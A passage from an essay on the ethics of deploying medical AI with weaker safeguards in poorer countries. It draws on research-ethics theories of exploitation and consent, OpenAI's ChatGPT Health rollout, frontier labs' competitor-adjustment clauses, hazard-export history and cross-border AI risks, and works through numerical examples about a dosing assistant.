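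They distinguish dumping from *ethics shirking*, which is failing to protect people from emerging harms because no law requires that protection. A company could enter a country for good reasons and still shirk. The dosing company would be shirking if it learned that its assistant was giving infants dangerous doses and fixed the fault only where regulators required it.

### Regulatory arbitrage in diagnostic AI

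Regulatory arbitrage means choosing to operate where the rules are easiest. In *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, Xu (2026) warns that developers may release risky diagnostic models in countries with little oversight, where patients would be harmed by the models' errors. Companies are already testing such tools in Africa, Asia and Latin America, often where nobody can independently check a diagnosis. Xu argues by analogy with substandard medicines and unvalidated medical devices, and does not document an AI company that chose a country for its weak rules.

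The same pattern of releases could have an innocent cause. Countries with few regulators also tend to have few doctors, and therefore the most to gain from a diagnostic tool. Where companies release their products doesn't show which explanation is right. Better evidence would be whether a company applied for approval at home and failed, whether it sells the same version in both places, and whether it left out safeguards that would have cost it almost nothing.

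Xu does not want to impose rich countries' liability rules everywhere, because the costs could keep useful tools out of places that have no other means of diagnosis and shut out local developers who cannot afford lawyers. Instead, Xu proposes that regulators in rich countries consider requiring their own developers to meet minimum standards of disclosure and record-keeping for similar medical AI wherever they sell it. The records would include the model version, its input and output, and what the clinician did with the advice. Xu concedes that even this may be too expensive for some clinics without outside funding. Still, it seems a sensible place to start, because a company that must disclose how its product performs in each country will find it harder to present weak enforcement as a local necessity.

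### ChatGPT Health

On 7 January 2026, OpenAI announced a version of its chatbot that can draw on a user's medical records and fitness apps. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (OpenAI, 2026) invited a small group of early users so the company could learn from them and refine the product. It excluded people in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom without giving a reason. *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (Axios, 2026) attributed the exclusion to local rules that require additional compliance measures. OpenAI confirmed that people in the UK and EU would have to wait until it had worked through those requirements, according to *ChatGPT Health* (Pye, 2026).

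OpenAI had planned to make Health in ChatGPT available to all users on the web and iOS within weeks. Instead, it opened the product in July to users in the United States (OpenAI, *Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). At the start of December, OpenAI's help page, *Health in ChatGPT*, still listed it as available only there.

On an unfavourable reading, OpenAI tested an unfinished health product on people whose laws required less of it. The United States has no general privacy law, and a lawyer at the Center for Democracy and Technology told Axios that each company therefore sets its own rules for health data. Australia's medicines regulator, quoted in Information Age's *Would you trust ChatGPT with your medical data*, said it monitors newly released products and may ask their owners for information, which suggests that scrutiny there can come after release. InSight+ (2026) reports that the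 first independent safety evaluation, published in February, found that advice about how urgently to seek care was inaccurate in more than half of the cases tested. Any testers outside the United States also helped to improve a product that is still unavailable in their own countries, which the demand for reasonable availability is meant to prevent.

On a favourable reading, this was an ordinary phased launch. In Lewis Silkin's *Ali Vaziri comments for Vogue Business on AI health chatbots* (2026), the lawyer Ali Vaziri notes that such launches are common in technology and that OpenAI may have planned one from the start. OpenAI also released the product in its own country, so it was not doing abroad what it would refuse to do at home.

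Excluding Europeans from ChatGPT Health may even have left them with less protection. Christakis points out in *The health AI agent rush* that they already ask ordinary chatbots about their health. OpenAI promised that ChatGPT Health would keep such conversations separate and that it would not train models on them. The difficulties under European law come from connecting medical records, so Christakis thinks OpenAI could have offered the privacy protections everywhere first and added the records later, where the law allowed.

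His point is weaker now than when he made it. In an earlier version of the help page, OpenAI promised not to train its models on conversations that used connected health data, whatever the user's settings. By December, it still kept the synced records out of training, but whether it could use conversations that referred to them depended on the user's general settings. Christakis had warned that companies can change such promises at any time.

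"Dumping" is the wrong word for this launch, but "compliance" doesn't explain much either, because a compliance measure can be a form to fill in or a clinical test that would have caught the bad advice. OpenAI should say which measures Europe requires and why users elsewhere can do without them. In a rich country, the reason is unlikely to be a lack of resources. *An AI health assistant Australians can trust*, from Australia's public health advice service, Healthdirect, describes combining ChatGPT with triage software certified under European medical device rules and with access to a nurse.

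### "Our competitors do it"

Competition gives companies another argument for weaker safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards it requires for models with dangerous capabilities. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards would also have to remain more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a similar provision, because Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little to the danger. Developers revise these policies often, so an assessor should read the version in force when a company relies on one.

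Both provisions assume that people can switch to another model. Suppose 100 people try to misuse a model and its safeguards stop 90. If 80 percent of those 90 can do the same harm with a rival's model, the safeguards prevent 18 harms instead of 90. The safeguards might then do more harm than good, for instance if they also block many legitimate users. But the rival's release is not evidence that the company cannot provide them, and 18 severe harms may still be well worth preventing.

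A dosing assistant is different, because most of its harm comes from its own mistakes. A rival's careless product in one clinic does not make patients in another any safer. The argument applies only if clinics would reject a checked assistant and buy the rival's. Suppose the rival's product suggests a dangerous dose to one patient in 100. Among 10,000 patients, the company's assistant would lead to 5 dangerous doses with a doctor's check and 50 without, while the rival's would lead to 100. If the company insists on the check and a share *q* of clinics switch to the rival, the total is

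5(1 − q) + 100q

This exceeds 50 only when *q* is above about 47 percent, so dropping the check would reduce harm only if nearly half the clinics would otherwise leave. The company could test whether that many would leave by offering both versions at their real prices in a few districts. Until it does, its prediction that clinics will leave deserves little weight.

Every seller can also make this argument at the same time. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the rival helps, since two careful companies cannot use it to undercut each other in turn. But on its own it would let both lower their requirements to just above those of the least careful developer in the market, so the condition about overall risk matters more. The company judges for itself whether it has met this second condition. A health ministry that buys for all its clinics can solve the problem more simply by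 requiring the check from every seller, so that no company loses a sale by providing it.

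## Test whether the terms are exploitative

A company can have a good reason for dropping a safeguard and still overcharge the clinics, take their data for nothing or make them sign away the right to sue. *Exploitation* is taking unfair advantage of someone, which can happen even when that person consents and benefits. The dosing company's offer is harder to judge than a clear case like slavery, which coerces and harms its victims, because the clinics would accept the offer and might well be better off.

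### Two deals that beat no deal

Suppose the assistant is worth $6 a day to a clinic without safeguards and $10 with them. It costs the company $2 to supply, and the safeguards add $3. The clinic gains what the assistant is worth minus the price, and the company gains the price minus its costs.

| Version | Price | Cost | Clinic gains | Company gains | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | $5 | $2 | $1 | $3 | $4 |
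| Safe, if safeguards cost $3 | $7 | $5 | $3 | $2 | $5 |
| Safe, if safeguards cost $8 | $10 | $10 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If safeguards cost $3, both the safe and unsafe deals leave everyone better off than no deal. The company prefers the unsafe deal because it gains $1 more than under the safe one, but the clinic gets $2 less, so the total value is lower. Omitting the safeguards may therefore be exploitative. If safeguards cost $8, the safe version costs as much as it is worth, so only the unsafe deal is viable. In that case, omitting them may be pragmatic.

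The dividing line is a safeguard cost of $4, which is the value the safeguards add. If they cost $5, the company could still sell a safe version that benefits the clinic, but the two would have only $3 to share, compared with $4 without the safeguards. Both could do better without them if the company passed enough of the saving on to the clinic.

In the first case, the company could charge $9 for the safe version, which would leave the clinic its $1 and earn the company $4. The remedy depends on what is stopping the company from doing this. If the clinic has no more than $7 to spend, a donor could add $2. If the clinic can't tell whether the safeguards work, an independent test might persuade it to pay. If the harm falls on patients rather than the clinic, the clinic may not want to pay for safeguards at any price, so somebody has to require them.

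### Unfair shares, unfair power and unmet need

The most widely cited account comes from the philosopher Alan Wertheimer, who held that one party exploits another by taking an unfairly large share of what they gain together. The victim may still benefit from the deal, but gets less than a fair deal would give them.

A fair split of the gains need not be equal, and the party that gains more can still be exploited. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) describes a hiker lost in the desert who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. If she values her life at $1 million, she gets 99.9 percent of the gain, yet the seller has plainly taken advantage of her. A clinic could gain far more than the company from a tool that saves lives and still pay too much for it.

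Wertheimer's own test compares the actual price with the price in an imaginary competitive market, where both sides are well informed and neither is under special pressure. Ross (2015), in *Addressing Potential Exploitation in Clinical Research on Human Subjects*, illustrates the test with a plumber who charges $200 for a call-out instead of the usual $50 because every other plumber in town is busy or on holiday. In the dosing example, competitors would push the price down to cost, which is $2 for the unsafe version and $5 for the safe one. The clinic would gain $4 from the unsafe version and $5 from the safe one, so it would buy the safe one. If safeguards cost $8, it would buy the unsafe one. The test therefore separates the two cases correctly, as long as "cost" includes a share of what the company spent on building the model.

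Ross reports that Wertheimer later conceded that every account of a fair transaction he knew of, including his own, had problems. One problem is that even a perfectly competitive market does not correct for differences in wealth. A clinic with $4 a day to spend could not buy the safe version at any price that covers the cost of providing it.

Other philosophers therefore look at how the clinic came to be so poor. Some build on Iris Marion Young's work on structural injustice, which examines how social institutions limit the options of disadvantaged groups. Hillel Steiner holds that a worker's low wage is exploitative only if an earlier injustice took away better options. Nicholas Vrousalis defines exploitation in terms of domination rather than fairness, so that one party exploits another when it uses its power over them to enrich itself.

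John Roemer's version includes a test that suits data well. Roughly, a group is exploited if withdrawing with its fair share of assets would leave it better off and leave a second group, which dominates it, worse off. Suppose the clinics left with their records and corrections. If another developer would offer them a better deal for that data, and the company's assistant would get worse without it, the clinics are probably giving more than they get.

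These accounts make it easy to blame the wrong party. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that those who profit from people's vulnerability need not have caused it. If a government neglects its clinics, it wrongs patients but does not necessarily exploit them. The neglect can still allow a company to exploit those patients, even if the company had no part in it.

Ruth Sample and Jeremy Snyder argue that exploitation is wrong because it is disrespectful. They say exploiters treat someone's unmet basic needs as a chance to make money, when they should make sure the deal meets those needs. This fits the way people talk about drug companies and the sick, but it is hard to derive a fair price from it. Two very poor people can trade fairly without meeting each other's needs, and a rich person can cheat another over a yacht. A government might also leave its clinics short of money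 if it knew that suppliers had to make up the difference.

| Term | Unfair division (Wertheimer) | Power and background injustice (Vrousalis, Young) | Disrespect and unmet need (Sample, Snyder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Would informed buyers pay this much if several companies competed? | Can the company charge this only because injustice left the clinic without alternatives? | Does it use up money the clinic needs for basic care? |
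| Data | Does the clinic get a fair return on what its data are worth? | Can the clinic refuse to share data and keep the assistant? | Would patients object if they knew how the company used their records? |
| Liability | Is the price lower to make up for the lost right to sue? | Does the waiver depend on courts too weak to strike it down? | Would an injured patient go without treatment? |
| Dependence | Can the company raise the price once staff rely on the assistant? | Can it change the terms without the clinic's agreement? | Would basic care collapse if the company withdrew? |

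Snyder and Ross think these accounts describe different kinds of exploitation, and that one deal can involve several. That seems right for identifying exploitation, but the accounts can imply different remedies. Where safeguards cost $8, a lower price would satisfy Wertheimer. Someone who thinks the company must meet patients' need for safe doses would have to ask it to sell at a loss or not sell at all, and not selling would leave the patients with nothing.

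### Can a deal be worse than no deal?

If the company may refuse to sell in the second country, it is puzzling how an offer that improves on refusal could be wrong. The argument runs as follows:

1. The company may permissibly stay out of the second country.
2. The company and the clinics both do better with the unsafe deal than if it stays out.
3. The clinics accept the deal freely and know what they are getting.
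4. The deal harms nobody else.
5. A deal that harms nobody and that all parties accept cannot be morally worse than no deal.
6. So the company does nothing wrong by offering it.

Step 5 is the *non-worseness claim*. Some philosophers accept its implications. *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* defends the related conclusion that people validly consent in many standard cases of exploitation, and that if valid consent can make an act permissible, those cases are not wrong.

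Wertheimer drew a weaker conclusion, which he called the Permitted Exploitation Principle. The unfair deal is still wrong, but it would also be wrong for a third party to prevent it. David Faraci's *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* similarly argues that we should take seriously the possibility of allowing some wrongs to do more good. Wertheimer's version is the one that matters to a health ministry, because a ministry has to decide what to permit more often than whom to blame.

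Ross lists six conditions for Wertheimer's principle, and the last is that the stronger party would not deal on fair terms. This condition fails in the first dosing case. If the ministry banned the unsafe version, the company would still earn $2 a day on the safe one, so a threat to leave would probably be a bluff. In the second case the company would not supply the safeguards, but it could sell the unsafe version for $3 and still make money. The principle may therefore protect the company's choice to leave out the safeguards without protecting the $5 price. Steps 3 and 4 are also doubtful, because the clinic signs the contract but its patients bear the risk.

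London objects to the first step because he thinks the argument excuses the stronger party from helping whenever helping is even a slight burden, while expecting the weaker party to accept very large losses to protect the stronger party's freedom. If people's control over their own lives matters that much, it matters for the patients too. He grants that a duty to help may not fall on any particular party until we know how society divides such duties. His point is therefore a stronger objection to a public research agency than to a software company.

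London also argues that Wertheimer's reasoning would allow researchers to dispense with consent. Asking for consent costs money, and some people refuse offers that would benefit them. If a gain in welfare can outweigh the wrong of exploiting someone, perhaps it can also outweigh the wrong of not asking. Wertheimer's defenders can reply that consent shows how the person weighs the gain against the insult of being exploited. London answers that, on Wertheimer's own view, people who consent to exploitation are still wronged. But even if consent doesn't make a deal fair, it can give outsiders a reason not to interfere, so Wertheimer's defenders seem to have the stronger argument here.

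Erik Malmqvist rejects step 5. In *Better to Exploit than to Neglect?* he argues that a voluntary, mutually beneficial deal can be worse than neglect when it takes advantage of unjust background conditions, because the exploiter becomes complicit in the injustice. For example, a company that overcharges clinics robbed by their own government profits from the theft, which it would not do if it stayed away. This explains why the company's conduct could be worse than staying away, but it gives the ministry little reason to refuse the offer, since patients would lose the assistant and the injustice would remain. The argument also does not apply where the clinics' poverty is nobody's fault.

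London also objects more broadly to reducing justice to benefit and consent. If a deal is just whenever both sides gain and agree, then each side's share depends on its bargaining power, and nobody asks how that power came to be so unequal. People with nothing to offer get nothing, and no deal has wronged them because nobody offered them one. In medical research, they are the people whose diseases do not interest companies in rich countries. In AI, they might be the speakers of a language with too few paying customers to justify testing the assistant in it. The objection does not show that a ministry should refuse the offer in front of it, but it does show that accepting the offer leaves open what the company, the government or richer countries still owe.

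### What a general rule can change

The non-worseness claim compares one deal with no deal, but a ministry can also change which deals companies offer. London observes that rules against exploitative trials set a minimum for what sponsors must give. If regulators allowed exploitation, sponsors who now treat communities fairly would face pressure to cut their offers or go elsewhere. Communities that would have had fair terms would get worse ones, so allowing exploitation would violate Wertheimer's own condition that the deal harm nobody else.

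*Against Permitted Exploitation in Developing World Research Agreements* (Wenner, 2014) compares such a rule to a minimum wage. A community that asks for better terms on its own loses the trial to another that asks for less. If a rule binds all or most communities, each can get terms that none could have obtained alone.

The dosing example shows how this works for safeguards. Suppose the safeguard is a doctor on the phone, who costs $300 a day however many clinics share the line. Split among 100 clinics, that is the $3 per clinic assumed above. A single clinic that insists on the safe version will get nothing, because the company will not spend $300 on a customer who pays $7. If the ministry requires the phone line for all 100 clinics, the company still earns $2 per clinic and each clinic gains $3 instead of $1.

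The outcome depends on how many clinics the rule covers. With 60 clinics, the line costs $5 per clinic, and the company only breaks even at a price of $7. If the rule binds fewer than 60, say because the others belong to a province that opted out, the company will sell the unsafe version to the clinics outside the rule and abandon those under it.

Wertheimer's defenders call such rules paternalistic. Wenner replies that a rule is not paternalistic if it helps communities get what they already want and cannot get by acting separately. She suggests they could help design it, somewhat as workers do through a union. She doubts they could enforce it alone, and proposes that regulators in the United States and the European Union help enforce it by using their control over access to the largest drug markets. For medical AI, a regulator could refuse to accept evidence from foreign pilots that left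 out affordable safeguards. That would influence companies that want approval in rich countries, but not those that plan to sell only in poor ones.

A rule can also drive suppliers away. After the objections to the Surfaxin trial, the company ran it in richer countries instead, and the Latin American hospitals never received the promised equipment and training. The fall in Indian trials under stricter rules suggests the same. Wenner concludes from the Surfaxin case only that rules must apply widely and leave sponsors a reason to come. She cites a 2001 estimate that testing a new tuberculosis drug would cost $26.6 million in a rich country and $9.9 million in a developing one. On those figures, a sponsor could spend another $16 million on host communities and still save money.

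That comparison assumes the sponsor's alternative is a rich country. If the alternative is another poor country with no such rule, a far smaller extra cost could move the trial. A software company doesn't face quite the same choice, because it can sell in both countries at once, and it will stay in the stricter one as long as sales there cover their costs. But Wenner accepts that public and non-profit sponsors have limited budgets, so a rule that raises their costs may mean fewer projects. If a foundation pays for the assistant and safeguards raise the cost of serving a clinic from $2 to $5, the same budget will reach only 40 percent as many clinics.

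The example also shows how much withdrawal a rule could tolerate. If a share *x* of clinics lose the assistant because of the rule and the rest get the safe version, the average gain is

3 × (1 − *x*)

dollars a day, compared with $1 without the rule. The rule leaves clinics better off on average unless more than two thirds of them lose access. But the clinics that lose it may be the poorest and most remote, so an average is not enough to justify the rule. If safeguards cost $8, every clinic loses access and the rule simply takes away $1 a day from each.

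Evidence about *x* is therefore worth paying for. The ministry should ask for the company's costs, including how the cost of safeguards falls as more clinics join. It can check whether the company already sells a safe version at a similar price in another poor country that requires one. It can also find out whether another supplier, perhaps a local one using a free model, would take over if the company left. Better still, it could introduce the requirement in a few randomly chosen districts and compare prices, withdrawals and patient harm with those in other districts. The company might pull out of the test districts to warn the rest of the country, so the ministry should run the test long enough for the lost sales to become costly to the company.

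### A share of the gains, or the product itself?

Research ethicists disagree about whether making the product reasonably available after a trial is the right remedy for exploitation. Critics at a 2001 conference objected that this requirement specifies the kind of benefit but not the amount, and that it gives the community nothing if the trial fails. They proposed *fair benefits* instead, under which a community may bargain for whatever it values most, such as health services, clean water or a share of the profits. The Hastings Center's *Research in Resource-Poor Countries* reports that CIOMS then widened its requirement in 2002 to cover knowledge as well as products, and that a 2015 draft dropped the phrase "reasonable availability."

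The supporters of fair benefits wanted a community's benefits to rise with its burdens, with its contribution and with what others gain. London, in work with Kevin Zollman, argues that bargaining is unlikely to produce this. When several communities want the same trial, they are in effect bidding in an auction. The sponsor chooses the one with the lowest costs and pays it roughly what the second cheapest would have accepted. If the costs of *n* communities are spread evenly at random over a range of width *w*, the winner's average gain is

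*w* / (*n* + 1)

With costs between $100,000 and $1 million, the winner gains $225,000 on average if three communities compete and $90,000 if nine do. The sponsor's profit does not appear in the formula, so these figures are the same whether the trial is worth $10 million or $10 billion. If a sponsor is more generous and covers most local expenses, so that costs range only from zero to $100,000, the average gain with three bidders falls to $25,000.

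The fair benefits proposal includes a public database of past agreements, so that communities can see what others received. London expects the database to help new bidders undercut earlier ones. Regulators could reject lopsided deals, but that would overrule the communities whose judgement the proposal was meant to respect.

The auction fits AI pilots better than it fits ordinary sales, because a company may pilot its assistant in only one or two countries but can sell it in all of them. It also assumes that the bidders are interchangeable, but a country with the only large collection of Hausa medical speech could bargain for much more.

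Both remedies apply to the dosing assistant. Where safeguards are worth more than they cost, the ministry should insist on the safe version itself, because a clinic that can trade it for a new roof may do so under pressure, leaving its patients less safe. Beyond that, the fair benefits approach is more sensible, because the clinics know better than any ethics committee whether they would rather have a lower price, staff training or a share of what the company earns from their corrections.

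### Does more money make up for more risk?

The company might offer to compensate the clinics for the missing safeguards. A clinic gains $3 from the safe version at $7, so it would gain as much from the unsafe version at $3. The company would then earn $1, less than the $2 it makes on the safe version, and would have a reason to supply the safeguards. If safeguards cost $8, it would keep selling the unsafe version, but at a lower price. A company that must fully compensate clinics for the $4 of protection it withholds will withhold it only when the protection costs more than $4.

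There is also disagreement about how much to pay people for a given risk. Ross regards taking part in a commercial trial as a form of labour and proposes a local living wage as the minimum. *Exploitation, Justice, and Parity in International Clinical Research* (2013) argues that people who bear equal burdens should receive equal benefits wherever they live. A local living wage protects people from the worst terms, but companies can still pay less for the same risk in poor countries, which gives them a reason to run risky trials there. Requiring equal benefits removes that reason, but some companies might then not run trials there at all.

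Neither of these makes an excessive risk acceptable. Malmqvist, in *(Mis)understanding Exploitation*, challenges the common assumption that avoiding exploitation in research requires protecting people from risks that the expected benefits do not outweigh. A risk can be excessive without being exploitative. A film studio that pays a stunt performer a fortune for a pointless and deadly jump may not be exploiting her, but the jump is still a bad idea. Higher pay can correct an unfair division of the gains, but a ministry has to set the risk limit separately.

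Compensation must also reach the people who are harmed. A discount on the assistant goes to the clinic, not to the patient who takes the wrong dose. If the company wants to rely on compensation, it should set aside money for injured patients and pay them without making them sue.

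## Decide who may accept the added risk

A ministry that raises the risk limit accepts danger on behalf of people who may know nothing about it. The company will usually cite someone's agreement, such as a patient's signature, a village meeting's approval or a government licence. Agreement can make a weaker requirement legitimate only if those who give it know the risk, have a real alternative, have authority to decide for everyone who bears the risk, and can change their minds later.

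### Patients and clinic staff

To consent, patients need to know that the AI system suggests a dangerous dose once in 200 cases, that no doctor checks it, and how this compares with the care they would otherwise get. The company can't give them that comparison if it has never measured it. The bioethicist Vina Vaswani points out in the Fogarty International Center's *The Ethical Use of AI Tools in Global Health Research* (2026) that doctors may find it impossible to explain to patients why an AI system gave a particular answer. But patients probably don't need to understand the model, since doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

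A lack of alternatives is harder to fix. In Britain, a government committee called the weedkiller 2,4,5-T safe if workers used it properly. The farmworkers' union replied that a low-paid worker often could not refuse to spray when the protective equipment was defective. A nurse whose employer requires the assistant and a patient whose only clinic relies on it are in a similar position. Having only one good option does not by itself invalidate consent, since people validly agree to the only operation that could save them. But a clinic could let patients ask for the clinician's own judgement instead, and if it refuses, their signed consent counts for little.

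Even valid consent covers only the patient who gives it, or a child whose parent consents. It cannot determine the risk limit for a country. The ministry has to set that limit before the first patient arrives.

### The community

In 2000, ethicists affiliated with the NIH published seven requirements for clinical research, including informed consent and independent review. They later added an eighth for research in developing countries, "collaborative partnership", under which local researchers, policymakers and communities decide for themselves whether a study is acceptable and meets their health needs. A community can consider effects that no single patient would, such as the district no longer hiring clinical officers.

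It is difficult to decide who can accept the added risk on a district's behalf. A meeting held in English might approve an assistant that works badly in Hausa, and the people most at risk would not have understood the discussion. A poor district also seldom has a consumer group or an engineer who could check the company's figures, so it would need money to hire an adviser whom the company did not choose. A district that has already dismissed its clinical officers can no longer withdraw, even if the contract allows it.

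### The government, and the charge of imperialism

A national government has the best claim to decide. It can make law, hire experts, bargain for all its clinics at once and cancel the contract. If it accepts the added risk and foreigners still object, they invite the charge of "ethical imperialism" that Ugandan researchers made against critics of the zidovudine trials.

The charge is serious because foreign critics who block the assistant lose nothing when a clinic has nobody to ask about a child's dose. They know less than the ministry about local diseases, staff and budgets, and they treat the standard their own health system can afford as a moral rule for everyone. Rich countries also ran far greater risks when they were poorer. At the peak, about three in every thousand workers building the American transcontinental railroad died each year. Many poor countries are also former colonies,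 and their people have heard before that foreigners know what is good for them.

The railroad also illustrates the best reply. Many of the men who built it were Chinese immigrants who could not become citizens or vote, so it is a poor example of people choosing a risk for themselves. In the mid-1970s Kawasaki Steel built a plant on the Philippine island of Mindanao to prepare iron ore for smelting, a process that pollutes the air heavily. A Manila newspaper reported that pollution concerns ruled out such a plant in Japan, but that the Philippine authorities had no objection to one on the "under-polluted" southern island. Ferdinand Marcos was then ruling by martial law, so his government's consent was very little evidence of what people living downwind wanted.

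The imperialism objection is therefore strong only when a government knows the facts and answers to the people at risk, and many governments meet those conditions only partly. Cheryl Macpherson, who trains research ethicists in the Caribbean, told the Fogarty International Center that poorer countries are more vulnerable to misuse of AI because they may be more eager for its benefits and more willing to "take that leap". Eagerness can be rational in a country with more to gain, but it may also lead the country to check less. Foreign critics would do better to ask whether patients had a chance to object than to decide for them. The ministry could give patients that chance by publishing the safety case and holding hearings before it signs.

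Critics can also say that they are only restraining their own companies. In January 1981 President Carter signed an order restricting exports of products banned or restricted in the United States, and President Reagan revoked it the next month. Such an order leaves other countries free to make the product themselves, but that freedom is of little use if they are unable to make it. The American withdrawal of the RotaShield vaccine, for example, ended Indian infants' chance of getting it.

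### Shue on exporting hazards

Carter's order came out of a wider dispute over exporting hazards. As rich countries tightened their safety laws in the 1970s, some companies sold restricted pesticides and drugs abroad or moved dangerous factories there. The American company Amatex closed its asbestos plants at home and opened others just across the Mexican border, where workers had no respirators and nobody told them of the danger. Multinational Monitor (1984) reported that few receiving countries would refuse every such hazard, but that none would accept a "wholesale flight of risk" from the industrialised world.

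The philosopher Henry Shue argued in "Exporting Hazards" (1981) that no institution has a right to inflict harm to hold down its production costs. Kliot, in *Book Reviews*, describes the essay as a discussion of who is responsible for foreign workers' health and safety, with asbestos work as one example. Defenders of the trade said that the poor country gained overall, since a dangerous job is better than no job. Shue was answering them, and on his view an overall gain does not excuse harm that threatens people's basic physical security. Asbestos work threatened it because the damage was bodily, life-threatening, irreversible and likely, and because it was harder to detect and predict than it had to be. Poor workers got no proper medical examinations, and employers did not share what they knew.

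The word "avoidably" matters most for AI. The dosing company would repeat the asbestos employers' faults if it kept no record of wrong doses and never tested its assistant in Hausa.

Shue also explained that a weak law does not show that a country accepts the risk, because a poor country that tightens its rules alone may lose the factory to a neighbour. Communities competing for a drug trial face a similar problem.

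The claim of overall gain was often doubtful in any case. An executive of the Velsicol chemical company defended selling the pesticide Phosvel abroad after the United States banned it, saying that this helped the hungry world eat. But more than half of the pesticide used in poor countries was used on export crops. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) calls it a failure of distributive justice when some people take the risks and others get the benefits. Another example it gives is testing drugs on people who could never afford them.

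Shue's principle needs a limit, because every country trades some safety for lower costs. American regulators have typically tolerated risks to the public of up to about one death in a million, and let workers face about ten times as much. If any added risk counted as inflicting harm, no factory could open anywhere. The principle also seems to condemn RotaShield, which would have killed some infants, but the vaccine would have improved the odds for each infant who received it, whereas omitting respirators only saved Amatex money. The dosing assistant resembles the vaccine if the patients who bear its risks are better off for using it, and the asbestos plant if the company omits a cheap safeguard and keeps the money it saves.

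Another objection is that protecting citizens is mainly a government's job. That is a good argument for having laws, but it doesn't justify withholding a warning that takes almost no effort to give.

### Prior informed consent for chemicals

Governments eventually agreed on a procedure for asking the importing country. They adopted the Rotterdam Convention in 1998, and it came into force in 2004, according to a guide from the UN's food and agriculture agency, FAO. It works in six steps:

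1. A country that bans or severely restricts a chemical notifies the Convention's secretariat. A developing country can also propose a pesticide that causes problems under its own conditions of use, as SPREP, the Pacific islands' environment programme, explains.
2. A committee of government-appointed experts reviews the case and may recommend listing the chemical. The conference of member countries decides.
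3. Every member government receives a guidance document on the risks of each listed chemical.
4. Each government decides whether to allow future imports. According to *The Prior Informed Consent (PIC) Procedure*, published by the Convention itself, a country that refuses must also stop making the chemical for home use and refuse it from every other source.
5. The secretariat publishes the decisions every six months.
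6. Exporting governments must tell their companies about the decisions and make sure that shipments comply.

A separate duty applies even to chemicals that are not on the list. According to the Rotterdam Convention's *How it works*, a country that exports a chemical it has banned or severely restricted at home must notify the importing country before the first shipment and every year after that. Shipments should carry labels and a safety data sheet.

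The procedure is better at informing governments than at settling who may accept the risk. One expert review serves many governments that could not afford their own, but each government consents to a risk that falls on the farm workers who spray the chemical. The introduction to the Rotterdam Convention (2015) calls countries that cannot monitor the import and use of chemicals "particularly vulnerable", and a well-informed government decision does not ensure that workers have protective gloves. Exporting countries can also keep a chemical off the list, because listing requires consensus. In 2013, some asbestos-producing countries again blocked the listing of chrysotile, the most common form of asbestos.

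### What an AI version would have to disclose

For AI, dropping a safeguard abroad would be a better trigger than a home-country ban, because developers can drop one even when no regulator has banned the product.

| Chemicals | AI systems |
|---|---|
| Notice that the exporting country has banned or restricted the product | Notice that the company provides a safeguard elsewhere and will omit it here, with the reason |
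| Guidance document on risks | The safety case, the assumptions that fail locally, error rates in local languages, the estimated residual risk and known incidents |
| Label and safety data sheet | A plain notice to staff and patients that no doctor checks the advice, which patients it is unsafe for and how to decline it |
| Repeat notice every year | Notice before any update that could change the error rate |
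| Published import decision | The ministry's published decision, with its reasons and conditions |

The company may be right that disclosing some technical details would expose trade secrets or help attackers, but a dosing error rate is not a trade secret worth protecting and would be of little use to an attacker. A bigger problem is that small ministries have nobody to read the documents. A shared secretariat could read them once for all its members, as the chemical committee does, though each country would still need its own local figures.

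The rule against favouring domestic producers should also be copied. A ministry that refuses a foreign assistant because no doctor checks it should also refuse an unchecked local one, or its safety rule is a trade barrier. Enforcement would be harder than for chemicals, because software does not pass through customs. The company would have to block accounts from countries that had refused the assistant.

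### Risks that no country can accept for others

If a country's consent can justify the risk of a wrong dose, it is because the harm stays within that country. Haines (2016), in *Risk, Consent, and Externalities*, starts from harms that cross borders. One country's transport emits greenhouse gases that affect others, and its demand for fish can deplete another country's stocks.

AI can cause this kind of harm. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-linked groups use it in cyberattacks. Several companies also added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites a European count of 11,079 cyber incidents in the year to June 2024, whether or not they involved AI. Only 322 affected several EU countries,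 but an attack with victims in one country can still come from another.

Suppose a country has a share *s* of the world's population. Releasing a model there brings its people a benefit *B* and causes an expected harm *H*, spread evenly over the world. A government that counts only its own citizens will approve the release if

*B* > *s* × *H*

whereas the world gains only if *B* > *H*. With 1 percent of the world's people, the government could approve a release that does almost 100 times as much harm as good. If the release saves 1,000 lives a year at home but adds a yearly chance of one in 1,000 of an epidemic that kills 10 million, it costs 10,000 expected lives a year, only 100 of them in that country. The government could be honest, elected and well informed and still say yes. Its consent is therefore not enough, because it has no authority over the other 9,900.

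So the ministry may be entitled to waive the doctor's check, which protects its own patients, but not a safeguard against making weapons, which protects everyone. The company also should not drop its identity checks in one country, because attackers anywhere could then try to open accounts there.

Downloadable models make the problem worse. A model's weights are the numbers that determine its behaviour, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers. A clinic with a poor internet connection has good reason to want this, since the model would work offline and the vendor could not switch it off overnight. But anyone with the weights can also copy them abroad, train out the safeguards and use the model unobserved. A licence that limits use to one country will not stop an attacker, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

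Only the harm that the release adds should count. A small model that can do little except check drug doses adds almost none, and a general model adds less if equally capable ones are already free to download. The ministry can't assume that a release adds little harm, so the company should have to show it.

Rich countries are in no position to criticise others for this. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people, so by the same formula its government could approve releases that do nearly 25 times as much harm as good. People in poor countries bear part of the risk from powerful models released in rich ones. They often have weaker defences, and they weren't asked to accept the risk either.

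### Who writes the global rules?

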